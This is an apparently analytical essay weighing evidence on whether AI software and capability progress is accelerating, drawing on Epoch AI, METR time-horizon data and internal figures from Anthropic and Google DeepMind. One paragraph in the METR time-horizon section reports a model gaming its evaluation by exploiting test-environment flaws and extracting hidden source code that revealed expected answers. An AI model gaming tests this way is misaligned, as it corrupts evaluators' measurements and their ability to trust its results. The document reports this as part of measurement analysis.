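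Whitfill, Snodin and Becker apply similar reasoning to METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They found that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Horizons have lengthened faster than compute growth can explain at that ratio. Attributing the rest to algorithms puts algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. The calculation assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so it cannot detect acceleration.

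### From 3x to 10x

Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, is a judgement based on these studies. He was first author on both the 2024 and the 2025 papers. Someone who saw only his headline figures of 3x in 2024, 6x in 2025 and 10x in 2026 might take them for a rising rate.

| Estimate | Models released | Measure of capability | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
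| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Prediction loss | 3x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues: main method | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6x | 1x–50x |
| The same data: one slope for all models | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | 2.7x–3.5x | 1.1x–6.5x |
| The same data: matching capabilities directly | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | 10x | 2x–400x |
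| The same data: regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | 20x | 7x–40x |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16x–60x | 2x–30,000x |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Recent years | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x |

The four results from Ho, Denain and colleagues are the most useful for separating the effect of the estimation method from that of the period studied, because they come from one dataset. They range from 2.7x to 20x, which is wider than the gap between 3x and 10x, so an analyst can get all of the apparent acceleration, or none of it, by choosing a method. The lowest result is probably too low. It relies on an estimate of the value of compute from all models at once, and since newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, it attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The regression on compute and date also has trouble separating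 the two, but in this case it attributes most of the gains to algorithms.

The increase could also come from a change in scope, since the 3x figure covers only pre-training. According to the newsletter, Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training progress adds another 3x a year, but it hasn't given its reasoning. If both figures are right and the gains multiply, the total is 9x a year with no change in the pre-training rate.

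Reasoning models may have had a similar effect in a single step. Spread over two years, their one-off gain of roughly tenfold on some benchmarks multiplies the annual rate of progress by about 3.2. A steady rate of 3x a year would then look like nearly 10x a year if measured over only those two years.

Whether this counts as acceleration depends on what is measured. If post-training contributed little before about 2022 and a factor of three a year afterwards, software progress as a whole sped up, even though pre-training progress did not. If reasoning was a single jump, the yearly rate should fall again once the measurement period no longer includes it. The newsletter's author says he does not know how fast software progress was before post-training became important, and without that figure the two cases are hard to tell apart.

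Ho and colleagues also used a different measure, loss on fixed collections of text, while the later studies use benchmarks that developers know about and may train for. Tuning a model to a test raises its score more than its general ability, which inflates the measured saving. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish results with those on which they don't. Models rated 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, compared with a rise in frontier capability of about 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, so tuning is probably a modest part of the explanation.

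The most direct test applies one method to an earlier and a later period. When Scher kept only models released from July 2024 onwards, the median was 17x a year, compared with 16x for the full sample, and the weighted average was 71x, compared with 57x. This is at most a slight increase, and the two samples overlap heavily because several of his thresholds had no earlier models to remove. The direct comparisons by Ho, Denain and colleagues also show no steady rise. Their yearly savings are 3x to 5x at the lowest capability levels, 300x to 400x at some of the middle ones and 2x at the highest, where the models are newest.

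One comparison across a longer period gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates how much more compute the older methods would have needed for the same score, and gets 2x to 5x a year. This is below 10x even though it includes gains from data and post-training, but it is based on only one pair of models and one benchmark.

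Together, the estimates are good evidence that the 3x figure is too low for recent software progress, because it leaves out post-training, but they are weak evidence that the rate has been rising. Capability trends steepened in 2024, which is an argument for acceleration that does not depend on compute estimates.

### Distillation and better data

Distillation can make a small model's training look far more efficient than it was. The small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the large model it learned from, so the record shows a saving that would have been impossible without that large model.

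A distilled model's reliance on a larger model hardly matters for questions about the spread of AI, since the larger model already exists and others can learn from it. Scher includes distilled models for that reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude them from their main estimate because they want to know what a frontier developer gains from its final training run. Including them lowers the estimate only from 6x to about 5x a year.

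That small difference suggests that distillation does not explain most of the measured progress. But developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, which weakens the test. OpenAI's o3, a frontier model at its release, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Training on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model, has the same effect and is even harder to trace.

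Better data of other kinds also counts towards measured progress. Ho and colleagues state that their equation cannot separate the effect of better text from that of an algorithm that learns more from the same text. Epoch AI's newsletter, following the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that data probably accounts for most of the gains. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite their text, add synthetic material, and aim the mixture at the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic text, as an example.

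Spending on data supports the argument. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had reached more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. This matters for forecasts because developers can buy data more readily than new ideas. If rapid growth in data budgets produced part of the recent progress, that part should slow when the budgets grow more slowly. The newsletter's author is not fully persuaded that data explains everything, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

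### When methods and compute go together

All the statistical estimates could be biased in a way that more data would not fix, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use, and that choice may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can make an estimate far too high or far too low.

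Suppose two laboratories each improve their methods by 2x a year and train on ten times as much text each year. In any given year, the stronger laboratory has methods twice as good as the weaker one's and uses ten times as much text, so its model performs as if it had 20 times the text. An analyst who can see the amount of text but not the quality of the methods concludes that ten times as much text improves a model by a factor of 20. A year later, the weaker laboratory's model also improves by a factor of 20, because it has ten times as much text and methods twice as good. The analyst attributes the whole improvement to text and measures no algorithmic progress.

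Now suppose the laboratory with worse methods compensates by using ten times as much text. This gives it only a fivefold advantage over its rival, so the analyst undervalues text. The improvement from one year to the next is still a factor of 20, but the analyst attributes too little of it to text. The same equation then gives algorithmic progress of 7.3x a year, although the true rate is still 2x.

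Whitfill ran a simulation with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, setting true progress at 45% a year. The standard equation gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the hidden quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Better algorithms could be correlated with either larger or smaller scale. A company with strong engineers may have both the best algorithms and the largest datasets, but a company that already leads because of its algorithms has less need to spend heavily on scale. Whitfill finds one hint that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, the exponent on data, β, is about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is a yearly term divided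 by that exponent, so using the experimental value would cut the rate about ninefold. The data part of their estimate would then be 1.1x a year instead of 2.5x.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there is another explanation for the gap. About 80% of the models with known compute in the 2024 study used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues point out that scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar losses over much of that range, so it was hard to distinguish the exponents using their data. The newsletter nevertheless describes the criticism as potentially devastating.

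The same bias could create a false acceleration. If the labs with the most compute once had the best methods, and those methods later spread to challengers that trained with much less, the correlation between compute and the quality of methods would move from positive to negative. Measured progress would then speed up even if methods had improved at a constant pace. No study has yet tracked this correlation over time.

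### Falling prices

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they have fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates the fall at about 13x a year. Individual cases can be much steeper. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a rate of more than 80x a year.

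These are prices for using a model that already exists, and they can fall without training becoming more efficient. Chips get cheaper, competition reduces profits, and engineers find ways to serve more users from the same machine. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper chips by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3x a year for algorithms. The match with the 3x for pre-training is something of a coincidence, since this figure concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

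Developers can also give up training efficiency to lower prices. A small model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends makes poor use of its training compute, but it is cheap to run.

Reasoning models often make the opposite trade, using less compute in training but more to answer questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23, an eleventh as much, and performed better when it reasoned before answering. But it generated about 60 million tokens, or pieces of text, to complete the Artificial Analysis benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model, eleven times the $3.40 for the older one.

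## What capability trends over time show

The studies of released models depend on estimates of training compute, which are rough and often missing. An analyst can check for a speed-up without these estimates by plotting the best score at each date and seeing whether the line gets steeper. The estimates are needed only to work out how much of the speed-up to credit to better software. The plots show fairly clearly that the leading indices have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, but it is much harder to tell what that implies about algorithms.

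### Eight curves on four measures

The most careful test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its analysts used four measures of capability. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. To each measure they fitted eight curves:

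| Curve | What it implies about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, then a new constant rate |
| A line with at most one break | Constant after the break |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Grows by the same percentage each year |
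| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the error on later ones, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process (expanding-window cross-validation). The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies. Finally, it dropped observations to check whether the best-scoring curve changed.

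On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as steeply. But several of the curves with a rising rate did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best, but there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could have gone unnoticed.

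Two features of the design favour the result. The analysts split the models into two groups already knowing that reasoning training had worked, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known. They also did not let any of the smooth curves bend downwards, so only the curves made of straight segments could show slowing progress.

Two earlier fits also show an acceleration. Epoch AI fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a continuous line that could bend once, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x for the speed-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues, using the scale underlying the ECI, also found a bend in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95x. However, when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of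 the time on average.

A bend found in this way is therefore weak evidence by itself. The steeper trend has continued since then, which is stronger evidence. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier is advancing by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

### The same past, different futures

A line with a bend and a smoothly steepening curve can be almost impossible to tell apart in past data. Epoch AI's bent line goes from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, and a quadratic fitted to that line over the same four years never differs from it by more than 1.4 points. The error bars on a typical frontier model's score are about three points either way, so seventeen such models aren't enough to show which shape is right.

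The bent line and the quadratic diverge after December 2025. The bent line keeps rising by 15.5 points a year, while the quadratic gets steeper and is ahead by 4 points at the end of 2026, 11 at the end of 2027 and 21 at the end of 2028. That 21-point gap is nearly as large as the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An exponential would rise above the bent line even faster, and a hyperbola would reach infinity.

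The two forecasts diverge because the bent line accelerates only once, in April 2024, while the quadratic spreads the same acceleration over the whole period and keeps accelerating afterward. A forecast based on the bent line would use a higher rate g, while one based on the quadratic would use a positive curvature k. By autumn 2026 the two forecasts were still less than three points apart, so the most recent scores are not yet enough to tell which is more accurate.

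### METR's time horizons

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the possible newer doubling time at four months. According to METR, a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

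In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days is growth of 3.6x a year, and 89 days is 17x. But the rows overlap, and the last one depends on few models. The change of tasks also mattered. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. That shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, with mostly the same models in both estimates. (The first row hardly moved because METR kept its old figures for the models from before 2023.)

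The latest figures don't settle whether capability growth is speeding up. As of October 2026, METR's data file put the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The longest horizon in the file was 17.4 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4.9 hours in November 2025, so the two point estimates imply a doubling every 73 days. But the interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, which would mean a doubling every 169 days at the lower end and every 38 at the upper end, ignoring any error in the Opus 4.5 figure.

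The tasks were too short for the models. Only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable on this set. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes the same point about Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate looked like a large jump. The interval around that estimate was 5 to 66 hours, so Lee could not tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

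Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon is about 11 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

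### From capability to software

Suppose the ECI is now rising m times as fast as before. How much faster must software progress have become? Call the old rate of improvement G. A share s of it came from software, and the rest came from growth in training compute:

G = (1 − s)·G + s·G

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the first term stays the same. All of the extra progress must come from software, which now contributes x times as much as it did:

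m·G = (1 − s)·G + x·s·G

Dividing by G and solving for x gives

x = (m − 1 + s) / s

Unless software supplied all of the earlier progress, x is larger than m, because software alone has to account for the whole speed-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in their units, and that better methods would have added about 0.30 of that with compute held fixed. That gives a rough value for s of 0.54, though their range for the second figure, 0.1 to 0.5, allows anything from 0.2 to 0.9.

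| Speed-up in capability (m) | Software speed-up if s = 0.2 | If s = 0.54 | If s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 1.85x (bent line) | 5.3x | 2.6x | 1.9x |
| 2.3x (14 points a year against 6) | 7.5x | 3.4x | 2.4x |
| 3.1x (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 11.5x | 4.9x | 3.3x |

The software speed-up multiplies the rate of progress measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, so it has a large effect on the yearly multiple. If software progress had been running at 3x a year, or 0.48 OOM, a 2.6x speed-up would raise it to about 1.2 OOM, or 17x a year.

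Even the central column is uncertain, because s should describe the period before the speed-up, but the estimate of 0.54 covers 2023 to 2025, and the speed-up falls in the middle of that period. Splitting the period changes the answer. If software added 0.30 a year on average, compute added the other 0.25. Subtracting that from the total leaves 0.10 a year for software before April 2024, when capability rose by 0.35 a year, and 0.44 afterwards, when it rose by 0.69. Software progress would then have sped up more than fourfold, from about 1.8x to about 14x a year. But the 0.10 is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If compute had added 0.20 a year, the speed-up would be 3.2x, and if it had added 0.30, the speed-up would be 7.5x.

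### Where the inference can fail

The formula assumes that compute growth has not changed. If compute of all kinds grows c times as fast as before (in OOM a year), the software speed-up is x = (m − c(1 − s)) / s. With m at 1.85 and s at 0.54, software progress need not have sped up if c is about 2.9 or more. If compute growth had halved, the software speed-up would be 3x rather than 2.6x. Slower compute growth deserves some weight, since Epoch AI's newsletter reported little growth in training compute over the year to early 2026.

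Besides adding compute to training runs, developers have built reasoning models that use far more of it to answer each question. Scores rise when developers teach a model to use a longer train of thought well, which is software progress, but they also rise when developers let the model think for ten times as long, which only adds compute. Epoch AI lists longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute at inference as changes that arrived within a few months of one another, so a plot of scores against dates can't separate their effects.

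Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem within the training budget. In its notes on individual models, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it estimates between 10% and 100%. Going from 10% to 100% increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold but total training compute by only 1.8x. An analyst who tracks the total would therefore miss most of the change and credit the resulting gains to better algorithms. This growth also has a limit, because once reinforcement learning makes up much of the budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget does.

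The measured speed-up, m, may be too high if developers have shifted their training towards the subjects that the indices test, because an index would then speed up even if research as a whole did not. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have openly targeted. The ranking of models also depends on the mix of subjects. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI, but 164 on a software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

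The ECI has no natural units, which is a deeper problem because the formula works only if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, whether the model is weak or strong. If points at the top of the scale are easier to gain, steady progress in software will look like acceleration.

This objection also applies to time horizons, even though they have natural units. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common view that horizons should eventually curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale, because a model that has learned to plan and correct itself over weeks should manage months as well. The curve would then bend even if the pace of research stayed the same. One reader objected that junior programmers who can handle a task of several weeks can't necessarily run a project of several years. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that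 their capability score explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but both measures could still be distorted in the same way, because both draw heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

### A step, a new slope or a narrow gain

The ECI record has risen faster since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. It rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 matches the value Epoch AI's trend line gives for the second half of September 2026, so the steeper slope has lasted about two years. If reasoning models had brought only a one-off gain, the ECI would have jumped in late 2024 and then returned to its old slope. The steeper slope could still be temporary if it depends on the growth of reinforcement learning from a small base.

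The same figures give little support to a rate that is still rising, though much depends on the endpoints. Measured from GPT-5 Pro, released only two months after GPT-5, the slope to Claude Fable 5 is 18 points a year. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's internal version of the index shows a further speed-up only when it includes unreleased models. Todd considered four explanations for the jump with Mythos in spring 2026: a fluke, an unusually large training run, a general skill at long tasks, and help from AI in Anthropic's own research. He found the first two the most plausible. For public models, the evidence therefore favours a rate that has been higher since 2024 but constant.

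It is less certain that reasoning training caused the change. The slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages two very different years. Their best score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year it rose 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. So non-reasoning models were also improving quickly in 2024, which matches the April bend in the earlier fits, five months before the first reasoning models.

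Two effects could reconcile this with Epoch AI's explanation. First, GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals at release, so the flat year may only be the time they took to catch up, and a trend that starts from such an outlier will look too shallow. Second, the earlier fits required a continuous line, which has to start bending early if the data contain a sudden jump. Both effects are probably present. If so, the true speed-up is closer to 1.85x than to 2.3x, and reasoning is only part of the cause.

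Acceleration may also be confined to tasks with answers that can be checked automatically, because those are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. But WeirdML is also scored automatically, and it shows no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for its unusual constraints, such as the limit of five attempts. If so, acceleration depends on whether developers train for a task, and automatic checking only makes them more likely to do so.

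Most of the evidence about messier work concerns how good the models are, not how fast they improve. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, partly because software can score all of them. METR itself found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Models could fall short of that standard and still be improving faster than before.

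Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of task AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This directly challenges the idea of a general acceleration, though it covers only four months at one company. METR's study of other domains, including self-driving and computer use, found exponential trends similar to the one in software. However, it dates from July 2025, less than a year after the first reasoning models, and similar long-run growth does not show that those domains also sped up. Forecasters therefore have much less reason to use the steeper slope for work that is hard to check than for programming or mathematics.

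## What evidence from inside AI laboratories shows

AI companies know things that outsiders have to estimate, such as how much compute each training run took, how good the unreleased models are, and how much of the research their AI systems do. Internal figures from three companies became public in autumn 2026, and they differ. Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they used to. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, and progress on OpenAI's own measure is only slightly faster than the public trend.

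### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

By far the most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's list of what they saw, as quoted by TheZvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, the compute spent on each kind of training, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency, which the studies of released models could only infer.

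The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did from October 2023 to October 2025, according to the assessment quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

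Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and not all METR staff agreed with it.

METR could see the compute for each kind of training separately, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This removes one of the main doubts about the public indices, where a shift of compute into reinforcement learning can be mistaken for better algorithms.

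Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's 1.9x. In a public report in August 2026, it stated that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also reviewed that report and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published, and at 1.7x in its later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express lists three such models that finished training between July and October.

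If new models keep landing above the line fitted to older ones, the rate may still be rising. The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x is only weak evidence of this, because it is small compared with METR's interval. An estimate that compares a single rate before October 2025 with a single rate afterward can support a higher g but not a positive k.

### What a doubling implies for software

Compute growth did not speed up, so the formula from the capability trends applies directly: x = (m − 1 + s) / s. Here m is the speed-up in capability, x is the speed-up in software, and s is the share of earlier progress that came from software. Nobody outside Anthropic knows s, so the table gives two values.

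| Speed-up in capability | Software speed-up if software supplied 50% of earlier progress | If it supplied 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 1.5x (low end of the AECI interval) | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| 1.9x (AECI estimate) | 2.8x | 2.3x |
| 2.8x (high end of the AECI interval) | 4.6x | 3.6x |
| 3x (high end of METR's judgement) | 5.0x | 3.9x |

If software progress at Anthropic had been 3x a year, a 2.3x speed-up (measured in orders of magnitude a year) would raise it to about 12x a year, and a 2.8x speed-up would raise it to about 22x. Starting from Epoch AI's best guess of 10x, a 2.8x speed-up would give more than 600x. That is hard to believe, which suggests that some of the 1.9x comes from something other than software.

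One possible explanation is a slow baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than in that period, capability has sped up by 1.6x instead of 1.9x, and software by 2.2x instead of 2.8x (with a 50% share).

AECI may also overstate the acceleration, because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the public measures accelerated on those tasks too. But according to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, and there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

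### Evidence the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depend on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

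So the AECI figure is the part of the case that outsiders can argue about, and the rest depends on trusting METR. There is some reason to trust it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. According to TheZvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their view. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

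But METR reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it all together. The full report might therefore not settle the matter even if Anthropic published it.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about the number. AI's contribution has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. People at Anthropic told METR that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that fully autonomous work has contributed less so far.

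The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress. If the earlier rate was 1.0, the current rate is 2.0, and AI supplied 80% of the added 1.0, the current rate without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so progress can be twice as fast as in the past without AI having doubled the speed of research. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between Anthropic's August statement and METR's findings, because Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the present with the past. METR also considers its interviews and surveys consistent with a full doubling from AI use, so the 1.7 is no more certain than the 80%.

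The cause of a gain matters for a forecast because better models could speed up research further, while a gain from hiring or a lucky discovery would not compound that way. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast and now works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### Why 12x at the desk is not 12x in research

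Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than any of these. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure was about half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. Before that, according to Todd, it was 4x with the first Mythos model and a median of 2x with Claude Opus 4.6. Self-reported productivity therefore rose about sixfold while the pace of capability growth, by METR's estimate, roughly doubled.

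METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because one person's gain is not the same as the company's, which would be true even if every answer were accurate. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed how code relates to research progress after Anthropic published figures for the second quarter of 2026. Not all of his colleagues accept his model, but its simplest case shows the problem.

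Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing ideas, planning experiments and interpreting results, and that every project needs both in fixed proportion. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which is the most that faster coding alone could achieve. The amount of useful code would also at most double, because each project needs a limited amount.

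If coding takes up half the week and becomes 12x faster, rather than infinitely fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8x. It would be 1.3x if coding took up a quarter of the week and 3.2x if it took up three-quarters.

If a company's code output more than doubles under those conditions, one of the assumptions must be wrong. Researchers may be using extra code in place of scarce judgement, for example by testing ten ideas instead of carefully picking one. That would be a real gain and could take research past the 2x limit. Alternatively, much of the extra code may be worth little. One reader of Kwa's post described product work in which people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

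In a survey, METR (2026) asked separately about "speed" and "value". Someone who uses AI to make a set of charts in ten minutes instead of a day has gained a lot of speed, but little value if nobody would have made the charts without AI. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI makes more valuable work possible. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also raised more basic objections to the company's staff survey, including the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in giving calibrated answers about their own speed-up.

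Controlled experiments should be more reliable than self-reports, but they have started to fail for a different reason. METR (2026) found that its study of software developers was systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the heaviest users of AI, so the measured gain is probably a lower bound. Self-reports probably overstate the gain, and the range between the two kinds of estimate is wide enough to be consistent with almost any view of how much AI helps.

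### Google DeepMind's steadier index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon that included figures from an internal index of 92 tests, which the company uses to track Gemini's progress. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The difference was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that its research as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

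Those two rates differ by a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference is not statistically significant after about six months, so it may be noise, or it may be a real speed-up that there are still too few models to confirm. The result counts against a large acceleration, but it is much weaker evidence against acceleration in general than the company's wording suggests.

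Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more investment and compute, not to AI speeding up research. If so, the software speed-up would be smaller than the 1.6x the formula gives for a capability speed-up of 1.3x.

The rest of the company's evidence is thin, and its survey covered only 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people had to correct about 88% of changes. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Anthropic likewise attributes a "large majority" of its merged code to Claude, so the share of code that AI writes does little to explain why one company would have sped up and the other not.

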